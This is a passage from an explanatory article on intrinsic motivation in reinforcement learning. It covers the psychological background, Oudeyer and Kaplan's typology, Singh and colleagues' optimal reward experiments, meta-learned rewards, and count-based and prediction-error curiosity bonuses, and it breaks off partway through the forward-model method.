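# Intrinsic motivations in artificial agents: drives for empowerment, learning and preserving agency

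## What an intrinsic motivation is

An intrinsic motivation is a tendency to act for a reward that an agent computes from its own experience, independently of any task, such as how much it has just learned or how much it can control. Extrinsic rewards come from reaching an outcome specified from outside, such as scoring points in a game, getting food or finishing a job. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change what it observes next, so rats, infants and robots are all agents. Psychologists first used the idea of intrinsic motivation to explain play and curiosity in animals that had nothing obvious to gain from them. Researchers in machine learning and robotics adopted it in the 1990s, hoping to build machines that keep learning when nobody sets them a task.

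### Reinforcement learning and information theory

Most artificial versions of intrinsic motivation use reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from rewards through trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some state s (for a robot vacuum cleaner, its position and battery level). It picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a number r, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. Learning consists in changing the policy so as to raise the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards,

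r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the agent will give up a reward of 5 now to get it.

The mathematics does not specify how the reward r is generated. An engineer can reward the vacuum cleaner for each gram of dust it collects or for each new room it enters, and the learning algorithm is the same in both cases. In this setting, an intrinsic motivation is one way of generating r.

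Many of these ways rely on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of an uncertain outcome Y, in bits, is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of an agent in the central cell of a small grid, which moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. The four possible next cells are equally likely, so the next cell has 2 bits of entropy. The move determines the next cell, so knowing the move provides 2 bits of information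 about it. If the floor were so slippery that the agent landed in a random neighbouring cell whatever it did, the entropy of the next cell would still be 2 bits, but the mutual information would be zero. A reward for entropy would therefore be the same on both floors, while a reward for mutual information between actions and outcomes would be zero on the slippery one.

### From monkeys with puzzles to curious robots

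In the 1940s, the dominant theory of motivation was Clark Hull's, which held that animals act to reduce physiological imbalances such as hunger. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that did not fit this theory. Harry Harlow's group found that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for long periods without extrinsic reward. The group proposed a "manipulation drive" as the cause and coined the term "intrinsic motivation" for it. Butler trained monkeys with only a view of other monkeys through a window as the reward, and Kish trained mice with only clicks or a movement of the cage platform.

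Adding drives to manipulate and to explore kept Hull's framework formally intact, but in 1959 the psychologist Robert White objected that exploration does not work like hunger. Hunger is homeostatic, meaning that the animal eats to correct a bodily deficit, whereas exploration corrects no disturbance of the body. White proposed that animals seek competence, the ability to change their surroundings at will. Daniel Berlyne looked instead at the properties of stimuli and observed that the most rewarding situations lay between the familiar and the completely new. White's focus on what an agent can do and Berlyne's focus on what it perceives both reappear in the computational work.

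Roboticists later borrowed their definition from Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000), which describes a person as intrinsically motivated when they do something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Psychologists often measure this by free choice. Participants work on a task, with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them the task is over, leaves them alone with it and some distractions, and measures how long they continue working on it. Ryan and Deci report, from a meta-analysis in a much-disputed area, that virtually every kind of expected tangible reward for performance weakens intrinsic motivation. Standard reinforcement learning has no counterpart to this effect, because a program that receives an intrinsic and an extrinsic reward adds them up and maximises the total. The shared term is therefore not enough reason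 to apply findings about people to machines.

Belikov credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity. In Schmidhuber's 1991 design, the agent predicts the effects of its actions and earns reward when its predictions improve. In 2004, Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and their co-workers explicitly linked such methods to the psychological literature, in work on agents that build collections of skills. Researchers in developmental robotics, who study robots that learn open-endedly as infants do, took up the same problem. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, asked whether a machine could have the kind of motivation that seems to make exploration rewarding for children, and built a system that rewards a robot for learning progress.

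### Three distinctions

Three questions about a motive are easy to confuse: whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic, whether the reward arises inside or outside the body, and whether someone values the activity for itself or as a means to something else.

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use a child's homework to distinguish internal from intrinsic motivation. If the child works to avoid punishment by his parents, his motive is external and extrinsic. If he works because he dreams of a certain job, his motive is internal but still extrinsic, since the homework is only a means to the job. If he works because he enjoys the mathematics, his motive is both internal and intrinsic.

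In these examples the first question still depends on the third, because "extrinsic" means "as a means to something else". Oudeyer and Kaplan think such a definition can be circular, and they replace it with one drawn from Berlyne. Berlyne called novelty, surprise and complexity collative variables, meaning properties that exist only through the comparison of one piece of information with another. By this criterion, a reward is intrinsic if it depends primarily on such comparisons, regardless of what the sensor readings mean. A reward for surprising readings from any sensor is therefore intrinsic, but a reward for a high reading on the battery gauge is not, because the designer had to know which sensor measures energy.

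The three questions can have different answers for the same motive. Hunger arises inside the body, but it is extrinsic by this criterion because it concerns one specific bodily quantity. An animal may still find eating rewarding in its own right, so valuing something for itself does not make the motive intrinsic. Curiosity is both internal and intrinsic, and the curious animal explores for the sake of exploring, whatever benefits its ancestors gained from doing so.

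A designer's exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, is harder to classify as a means or an end. According to *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, designers can add such a signal to a task reward by a fixed formula or use it alone. In the first case, the designer usually wants the bonus as a means to better performance. Within the agent, however, the bonus is not a means to the task reward. It measures novelty, the agent's own program computes it, and the learning algorithm treats it the same way as the task reward. If the designer sets it too high, the agent will keep seeking novelty at the expense of the task. Whether something is a means or an end therefore depends on whether we are asking about the designer or the agent.

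*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a reward extrinsic if it is a fixed function of state and action, like the taste of sugar, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy. One example is the reward −log π(a|s), which is larger for actions the agent's current policy makes less likely. As the agent forms a habit, the reward for following it shrinks, so the agent changes its own reward by learning.

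This criterion is partly right, but it misclassifies some cases. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give empowerment as an example of an intrinsic reward. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its own future from a given state. As Belikov points out, this is a maximum over every way of choosing actions, so it depends on the state, the environment and the available actions, not on the policy the agent follows. Applied strictly, the criterion would therefore make empowerment extrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion counts empowerment as intrinsic, but it excludes any drive to stay alive that refers to a particular quantity such as energy or temperature.

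### A typology

Oudeyer and Kaplan also sort intrinsic rewards by what the agent compares.

| Class | What the agent compares | Example of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | What it expected with what it then perceived | The size of its prediction error, or the fall in that error as it learns |
| Competence-based | A goal it set itself with the result it reached | The shrinking distance between goal and result over repeated attempts |
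| Morphological (measures of the sensorimotor stream) | Several sensor and motor channels with one another at the same time | The strength of the short-term correlation between channels |

In the first two classes, the reward for a given situation typically changes as the agent learns, and a situation that was once rewarding may stop being so. The third class uses no memory of past learning, so the same pattern keeps earning the same reward.

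The first two classes can also produce very different behaviour, because the ability to predict something is only loosely connected to the ability to change it. A robot may learn to forecast the light through a window very well without having any control over it. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify empowerment as knowledge-based, along with other measures built on probability distributions, although it measures control. Baldassarre and colleagues describe how later researchers split the knowledge-based class into novelty (a stimulus that is not in the agent's memory) and surprise (an event that contradicts an explicit prediction). For example, a familiar cup missing from its shelf is surprising but not novel.

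Intrinsic rewards need not favour exploration. If E is the prediction error and C a constant, a reward of C·E sends the agent towards whatever it predicts worst, while C/E sends the agent towards what it already knows. Oudeyer and Kaplan count both as intrinsic.

### Which reward comes first

In most theories of behaviour, extrinsic reward is the ultimate goal, and an animal explores because exploring leads to more food later. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, gives the evolutionary version of this view. Intrinsic motives might have evolved because they lead animals to acquire knowledge and skills that later help them survive and reproduce.

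Moreno-Bote and colleagues reverse the order by placing a single permanent objective at the top, which the agent pursues by maximising an intrinsic reward. Their most developed candidate is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent seeks the widest variety of future actions and states. Temporary drives come below the objective, followed by goals, which end when the agent reaches them. On this view, food and drink are a means to keep going. An animal without water will soon be unable to move, so the objective gives rise to thirst, and thirst to the goal of reaching one of two nearby wells. After the animal drinks, the goal and the drive end, but the objective remains.

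The evidence cited for this view includes rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food, and monkeys that give up rewards for information that brings them no reward. These findings count against any theory in which food and drink are the only rewards. But they are also what we would expect if animals had separate rewards for food and for information, with neither a means to the other.

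In one simulation, a four-legged robot rewarded for varied paths learned to walk, jump, turn and rotate. The same robot rewarded for rightward speed learned only to run to the right. Moreno-Bote and colleagues see this as a general fault of fixed rewards, because the best policy for such a reward assigns one action to each state. That seems too strong. Rightward speed is a very narrow reward, and a policy with one action per state can still produce varied behaviour in an animal whose hunger, thirst and surroundings keep changing.

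They argue for a single objective on the grounds that several would lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a theorist explains varied behaviour with several extrinsic reward functions, such as one for food and one for money, each active part of the time. Something must determine which one is active. If that is a higher reward function, something must determine when it applies, and so on without end. They call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, a little man in the head who would need another little man in his own head. An objective that is always active avoids the regress because nothing has to switch it on.

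The regress argument rules out an endless stack of goals, but it doesn't establish what must be at the top. A single extrinsic reward would also stop the regress, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues depict extrinsic reward maximisation as a hierarchy with one reward at the top. Their case against that arrangement therefore has to rest on the narrow behaviour it produces and the difficulty of discovering the reward function.

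It is also doubtful that whatever selects among drives has to be a goal. An animal might act on its largest deficit, drinking when its thirst exceeds its hunger. That rule is a mechanism and needs no aim of its own. One can ask why the animal has the rule, and the answer lies in its ancestry, but the same question arises about a single objective. One could reply that comparing thirst with hunger requires a common scale, which amounts to a single objective. That may be true, but the objective would be made of extrinsic parts.

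Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue more convincingly that an intrinsic objective reduces the number of arbitrary choices a designer must make. Without one, the designer of a dishwashing robot must decide what each clean plate, intact glass and saved unit of energy is worth, and those values may work badly once the robot moves to a canteen that has no glassware. An intrinsic objective still requires some choices. Their formula adds the entropy of the agent's actions to α times the entropy of the environment's responses. With a negative α the agent prefers predictable transitions, which approximates empowerment; with a large positive α it seeks surprising ones. The regress argument doesn't help choose α, and they list the choice between rival theories of intrinsic motivation as an open question.

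The two orderings may conflict less than they appear to, at least where the first is a claim about evolution. Such a claim concerns whether exploration helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce. It doesn't settle whether the animal now explores in order to eat or eats in order to go on exploring, which depends on the reward that its learning maximises. An animal could have inherited its curiosity because curiosity led its ancestors to food, and still explore when it is full, without regard to food.

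## Why evolution would produce intrinsic rewards

Curiosity was useful to animals' ancestors, but this does not explain why natural selection would make exploration itself rewarding. Why not reward only behaviour that directly helps animals survive and reproduce, such as eating and mating, and let them learn the rest? Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this question into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve for small artificial worlds.

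### The optimal reward framework

The framework separates fitness from reward. Fitness is a score for an entire life, such as the number of offspring. Reward is the signal from which the animal learns, moment by moment, and the animal's own brain generates it. Evolution cannot teach an animal anything during its life, but it can shape which events the brain rewards. The best reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness over the environments it may meet:

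r\*_A = arg max_{r_A ∈ R_A} 𝔼_{E∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r_A), E⟩} [F(h)]

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and memory. R_A is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and r_A is one of them. E is an environment drawn at random from P, the distribution of environments the agent may face. ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ denotes the agent living in E and learning from r_A. The history h is everything the agent observes and does in that lifetime, and F(h) is the lifetime's fitness. The inner 𝔼 averages over the ways a lifetime in one environment can go, and the outer 𝔼 averages over environments. The arg max selects r\*_A, the reward function with the highest average fitness.

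The formula contains two nested searches. Evolution searches across lifetimes, so the reward function comes to reflect what all the environments have in common. The agent searches within its own lifetime and learns what is specific to its environment. For example, if food always comes in boxes but their locations vary between environments, evolution can make opening boxes rewarding, while each agent has to learn how to find the boxes in its own environment.

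The set R_A always includes the fitness-based reward, which is given only for events that raise F. By definition, then, the optimal reward cannot do worse than the fitness-based one. An experiment can show whether some other reward does better by a worthwhile margin, and what that reward is given for.

### Boxes that are empty for half a lifetime

The first experiment takes place in a 6 × 6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. Boxes stand in two of the four corners, so there are six possible environments. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, and eat. A closed box normally contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step. Otherwise, the agent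 is hungry.

The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action in each state and updates the table after every step. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status, and ignored the agent's location.

The experiment had two conditions. In the "constant" condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the "step" condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The first half of that life is an extreme version of childhood, in which nothing the agent does can raise its fitness.

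The table compares the best reward function in each condition with the best "eating-only" one, which gives one value to all satiated states and a lower value to all hungry states.

| Agent's situation | Constant: best | Constant: eating-only | Step: best | Step: eating-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
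| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives 0.1 or 0.2 for getting a box half-open, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. In the step condition, a hungry agent gets −0.01 for opening a box and −0.05 for anything else, so opening boxes is still its best option. The agent therefore spends the foodless half of its life opening boxes, and has learned the way to them by the time food appears.

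The eating-only reward loses because it treats all hungry states alike. Until the food appears, opening a box gets the same reward as walking into a wall, so the agent has no reason to practise. The small penalty for hunger helps a little, because it makes actions the agent has already tried look worse than those it hasn't, which leads it to explore. A simpler version that gives 0 for hunger lacks this benefit, and it did much worse.

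The two rewards also led to different behavior. The eating-only agent mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth and ate from both boxes. This is faster because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat. A reward for play therefore raises fitness only if it is the right size relative to the reward for food.

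### A worm that the agent cannot see

In the second experiment, the agent is a bird in a 3 × 3 grid whose three rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from the worm's cell. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Each worm eaten adds 1 to the bird's fitness.

This agent plans instead of using Q-learning. It counts how often each action has led from one observation to another, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and works out the best course of action. Its model wrongly assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, so the agent can't take into account that it has just found a corridor empty.

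Singh and colleagues considered rewards of the form

r(s,a) = β_F φ_F(s) + β_c φ_c(s,a,h), with φ_c = 1 − 1/c(s,a,h).

The first feature, φ_F, is 1 when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise. In the second, c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. An action it last took two steps ago scores 0.5, and one it last took 100 steps ago scores 0.99. The search was for the best pair of weights, β_F and β_c, which determine how much each feature counts.

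In a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. A bird with the best reward function, which had weights of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency, ate 408.7. The eating-only bird did worse than the random one because its model kept predicting food where it had once found food, so it got stuck. The recency reward makes repeating the same actions less rewarding than trying others, so the bird keeps searching the corridors systematically for its whole life, even though the reward doesn't correct its model.

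An earlier experiment, in Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), produced a more ordinary drive, an aversion to thirst. Food was in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only freedom from hunger counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best reward for eating alone penalised thirst. The penalty builds in the knowledge that water matters, which an agent rewarded only for eating has to discover. Here too the size of the reward mattered. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some agents with a stronger aversion to thirst drank more than they needed and ate too little.

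### Why the gap pays, and when it should vanish

In these experiments, the reward that raises fitness most differs from fitness itself, partly because lives are short. Fitness depends on the whole life, including the time spent learning, so a reward that speeds up learning has an advantage. Singh and colleagues accept that even the simple eating reward would lead to the best policy given enough time, an unchanging environment and a learning method that is sure to converge.

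This also distinguishes intrinsic rewards from shaping rewards, which engineers add to help an agent learn faster without changing which policy is best. A shaping reward's influence fades as the agent learns, and in the boxes world it might fade before the food arrived. A shaping reward could not help the bird at all, because the policy that maximizes the eating reward in the bird's model is a bad one.

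Limits on computation are a second reason. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked whether designers should give an agent the same goal they have. They returned to the three corridors but let the bird see the worm from anywhere, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away, so the eating-only reward was optimal at a planning depth of eight or more. At a depth of zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths the recency reward helped greatly, because a worm beyond the planning horizon gave the eating-only bird no reason to prefer one move to another. In some cases the better reward helped as much as planning at least two steps further ahead.

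Memory can be the limit instead. In the version where the bird could not see the worm, Sorg and colleagues added an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked. It ate 0.115 worms per step in the long run. A bird without this memory ate 0.075 with the best reward and almost none when rewarded only for eating. The recency reward therefore recovered roughly two thirds of the worms lost through lack of memory.

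The best reward can change with the agent's limitations. In another experiment, the shortest route led through a dark room of two cells that the agent's sensor could not tell apart. The agent rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward function heavily penalised errors in the agent's model and slightly rewarded rarely tried actions. With it, the agent learned to go around the room, and its intake rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, close to the maximum. For this agent, evolution would therefore favour avoiding the unpredictable rather than seeking it.

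The third reason is that environments vary. If every life took place in the same surroundings, evolution could in principle build in the behaviour itself. A reward is more useful when environments share some features and differ in others. Sorg and colleagues tested the reward function they had found for the dark room in a world where a fan blew the agent back. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 under a reward tuned to that world and 0.034 under a reward given only for eating.

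Without these limits, reward should no longer need to differ from fitness. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent would gain nothing from a goal other than its designer's. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who similarly concluded that a person who fully understood the causes and statistics of the world would do best by maximising their expected number of descendants, and that only someone without that understanding benefits from also valuing food and sex.

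Even a perfect planner would explore an unfamiliar forest if what it might find was worth the effort. But it would explore only as a means to its other goals, and it would never spend effort on information it could not use.

### Animals that explore without reward

In experiments that Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite, the monkeys gave up some reward to get such information. That is stronger evidence than curiosity that requires no sacrifice. The rats that chose the maze over free food provide weaker support, because although hunger is an unlikely motive when food is free, a rat might still explore in the hope of finding something better. In older experiments that Singh and colleagues describe, even hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places.

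None of this shows that the reward for exploring is inborn. Psychologists call a reward primary if evolution built it in, and secondary if the animal learned to value it because it predicted a primary reward. For example, a rat that has often found food while exploring might come to like exploring. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to think curiosity is primary instead. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. Also, a secondary reward loses its power unless it is regularly paired again with the primary one, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without this.

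Insects may also have such motives. Belikov cites a study by Galpayage Dona and colleagues in which bumblebees rolled balls of a suitable size without any external reward, and he attributes the behaviour to intrinsic motivation. A bumblebee has about a million neurons, so if he is right, such a motive does not require a large brain. However, the absence of food does not by itself prove that the bees found rolling rewarding, since they might have been using movements that evolved for another purpose. The evidence is more direct for exploration in mammals, because experimenters have used the opportunity to explore as a reward to strengthen other behaviour.

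### Rewards that computers have searched for or learned

Trying tens of thousands of reward functions one by one is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced this search with a method that adjusts the reward function during the agent's life, in small steps that improve the designer's objective.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) returned to learning across many lifetimes. Each agent started life with a random policy, and only the reward function carried over from one life to the next. The reward function was a recurrent neural network, which has a memory. It received the agent's whole history, so it could take into account where the agent had already been. The agent learned from this reward alone. The researchers then calculated how a small change in the reward function would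 have altered the agent's learning, and therefore the extrinsic reward it collected over its lifetime. They changed the network to increase that extrinsic reward.

One of Zheng and colleagues' test worlds contained an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moved between lifetimes. A good reward function has to send the agent to unvisited cells until it finds the goal, and back to the goal from then on. They report that the learned rewards captured this kind of exploration and exploitation. The rewards also still worked when the researchers changed how actions affected the world or used a different learning agent, whereas policies carried over from earlier agents generalised poorly. They attribute this to a reward function encoding what to strive for, while a policy encodes how to do it. This may be one reason evolution would store knowledge in rewards,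 since an animal's body changes as it grows and a fixed set of movements would soon stop suiting it.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that evolution found curiosity because exploring early in life leads to higher rewards later. They searched for short programs that would make an agent curious. One part of each program computed an intrinsic reward from what had just happened, and another combined it with the task reward, taking into account how much of the agent's life had passed. They tested programs first in environments that needed little computation and discarded those that failed.

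The search found two programs that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had published before. They matched or beat published human designs in tasks as different as navigating a grid, landing a spacecraft and controlling simulated walking robots. This supports the claim that selection for lifetime reward can produce curiosity. But the programs were built from components that people had already found useful for the purpose, such as neural networks and memory buffers, whereas evolution had to start without them.

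In *Meta-learning adaptive intrinsic reward weighting for curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, Ziki (2026) kept the curiosity reward fixed and trained a recurrent network to decide how much weight that reward should get relative to the task reward. After training on two grid-world tasks, the network was tested on others from the same family of simulated worlds, where it led to higher task rewards than the curiosity-driven methods used for comparison.

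Language models can now write reward functions as program code. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions from a description of the system and the task, and later rounds refine the best ones. The system in *R^2E* (2026) is closer to biological evolution. A language model uses the two best reward functions as parents, recombining their parts and adding mutations. The model is instructed to make every part match a clear behaviour, such as approaching the goal or moving smoothly. Both systems select rewards by how well they serve a task, as the optimal reward framework does, but neither searches specifically for curiosity.

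*Habitats* (2026) departs further from the framework, because it has no external measure of fitness. It maintains a population of reward functions, each with a policy trained on it, and tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy does best on its own reward and also beats random behaviour. This can produce varied goals, but it doesn't help explain why curiosity would be useful, since a reward function can survive without being useful for anything else.

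*Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) is a first step towards showing how intrinsic motivation could arise from a basic drive to survive. The researchers trained agents to collect rewards in a grid world of two rooms. The poorer room contained an object that gave no reward, but visiting it opened the way to the richer room. The object's position and identity changed from trial to trial, so the agents could not memorise a place or a shape. Networks with and without memory learned to seek out the object.

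The researchers interpret this as an emerging intrinsic preference. It is better described as a learned means to reward, because the object always led to more reward in training. Animal researchers would call its value secondary. To show an intrinsic preference, the agents would have to keep approaching the objects long after the objects had stopped opening anything. The experiment also didn't test survival, since the agents' only task was to collect rewards.

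### Objections

Critics of evolutionary psychology often complain that a past advantage can be invented for any trait. The optimal reward framework avoids the crudest version of this problem because a computer can calculate which reward works best, but the result still depends on what the researchers put in. Singh and colleagues chose the probability of a box closing so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. They also gave the bird a recency feature because they expected it to help, so the search only had to find the feature's weight. In the dark room example, the same framework favoured avoiding what the agent could not predict. Predicting curiosity in a particular species would first require independent measurements of its limits and its ancestral environment.

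More systematic simulations depend less on one convenient environment. In *Merits of curiosity*, Gruaz et al. (2024) generated environments with abstract features of different real situations and compared agents that sought six different intrinsic rewards. The planning experiment also suggests a test on animals. If its result generalises, intrinsic rewards should matter most to animals that can plan ahead, but not far. Biologists could look for this pattern across species, although they would need a measure of planning that does not depend on curiosity.

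Curiosity could also be a by-product of homeostasis, the upkeep of an agent's own internal conditions. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, criticise researchers for writing motives such as "novelty is good" into agents by hand. They suggest that an agent whose objective is homeostasis might come to explore without any reward for exploring. A network that learned to keep itself going in many different environments could acquire exploration as part of its general behaviour. This is a proposal based on a hypothetical architecture rather than an experimental result, but the agents in the two-room world show how easily a network can learn to seek something that has no reward of its own.

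We often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an animal explores out of habit or because it finds exploring rewarding. Better evidence is that animals will learn other things for the opportunity to explore. An animal that merely had a habit of exploring would explore when it could, but the opportunity would have no reason to act as a reward. This favours a reward for exploration, at least in the mammals that psychologists studied. It doesn't show that the reward was selected for its own effects, since it could have been a by-product of some other useful feature of the brain. A by-product is less plausible if curiosity is harmful, and animals' willingness to cross an electrified grid to explore suggests that it can be.

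Singh and colleagues mostly accept that the framework erases the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. In their view, the two differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Sex is more directly connected to reproduction than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, also argue for a continuum. Some evidence from neuroscience supports this view. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), the brains of humans and other animals process the two kinds of reward in similar ways, or at least in highly overlapping circuits.

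These points concern where rewards come from and what the brain does with them, so they are compatible with a distinction based on how the reward is computed, such as Oudeyer and Kaplan's. Singh and colleagues call the reward for opening boxes in the experiments intrinsic because its benefit is indirect. It is extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion because it refers to a particular kind of object, and only the bird's recency reward is intrinsic. This difference matters in practice because the reward for opening boxes would be useless in a world without them, while the recency reward would work as before.

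## Rewards for novelty and surprise

The worm-eating bird could keep track of when it had last tried each action because its world had only nine cells. A program that learns a video game from the screen may never see exactly the same image twice, so it needs some other way to tell what is new. Researchers have tried estimating how often the program has seen something similar, measuring how badly it predicts the effects of its actions, and measuring how badly it imitates a fixed random network.

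Rewards based on similarity counts or the random network encourage agents to seek novelty, while rewards based on errors in predicting an action's effects encourage them to seek surprise. Gruaz et al. mention that monkeys look longer at images they have not seen before, an example of novelty, and that babies would rather play with a toy car that seems to have passed through a solid wall than with an ordinary toy, an example of surprise. The line between the two may not be sharp. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) derives both from one formula, which gives novelty at one setting of a parameter and surprise at another.

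Engineers mainly want these rewards for tasks where extrinsic reward is sparse. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps and enemies. The first level has 24 rooms. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), an agent that acts at random earns a reward about once every half a million steps. An agent using ordinary trial and error therefore gets almost no reward to learn from.

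### Counting visits

In a small world, the agent can store a table of counts, N(s,a), and add 1 each time it takes action a in state s. It then receives a bonus of

β / √N(s,a)

where β sets the size of the bonus. The square root comes from statistics: the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the bonus follows how much the agent still has to find out.

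With images, nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the table with a density model, which assigns a probability to any screen on the basis of the screens seen so far. At each step, the program notes the probability ρ of the current screen, trains the model on that screen once, and notes the new probability ρ′. It then works out what count would have produced the same rise in a simple table of frequencies. If the screen had appeared N̂ times out of n̂, its frequency would have gone from N̂/n̂ to (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Setting these equal to ρ and ρ′ gives the "pseudo-count":

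N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose one viewing raises a screen's probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then 1.94, as if the agent had seen the screen about twice. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. It falls quickly at first, then slowly, and never reaches zero.

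Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew with further crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. However, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between common and rare events was also inaccurate. The pseudo-counts are therefore better read as a ranking of familiarity than as a number of visits.

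*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another way to build such counts. A method by Tang and colleagues converts each state into a short code and counts the codes, so similar states can share a count. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) uses a neural network as the density model, but the theory then requires the network to learn more slowly over time.

Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points on Montezuma's Revenge. Within 50 million frames, the agent with pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms consistently, and one run reached 6,600 points. Across 60 Atari games, a standard learning algorithm failed to do at least 50% better than random play in 15 games without the pseudo-count bonus and in 10 with it.

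### The error of a forward model

A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. If the reward is the model's prediction error, the agent seeks situations where it cannot yet predict the results of its actions. This works badly if the model must predict every pixel. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of each leaf, so the agent would remain curious about the leaves forever, even though they do not affect it.

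Their solution was to predict only a summary of the image, and to learn a summary that leaves out such details. At each step, the program does three things:

1. An encoder φ turns the images before and after the action into two lists of 288 numbers, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Training improves the guess by adjusting both the inverse model and the encoder. Leaves do not help to identify the action, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent them.
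3. A forward model predicts the second list from the first list and the action. Its prediction is φ̂(sₜ₊₁), and the reward is its squared error, scaled by a constant η:

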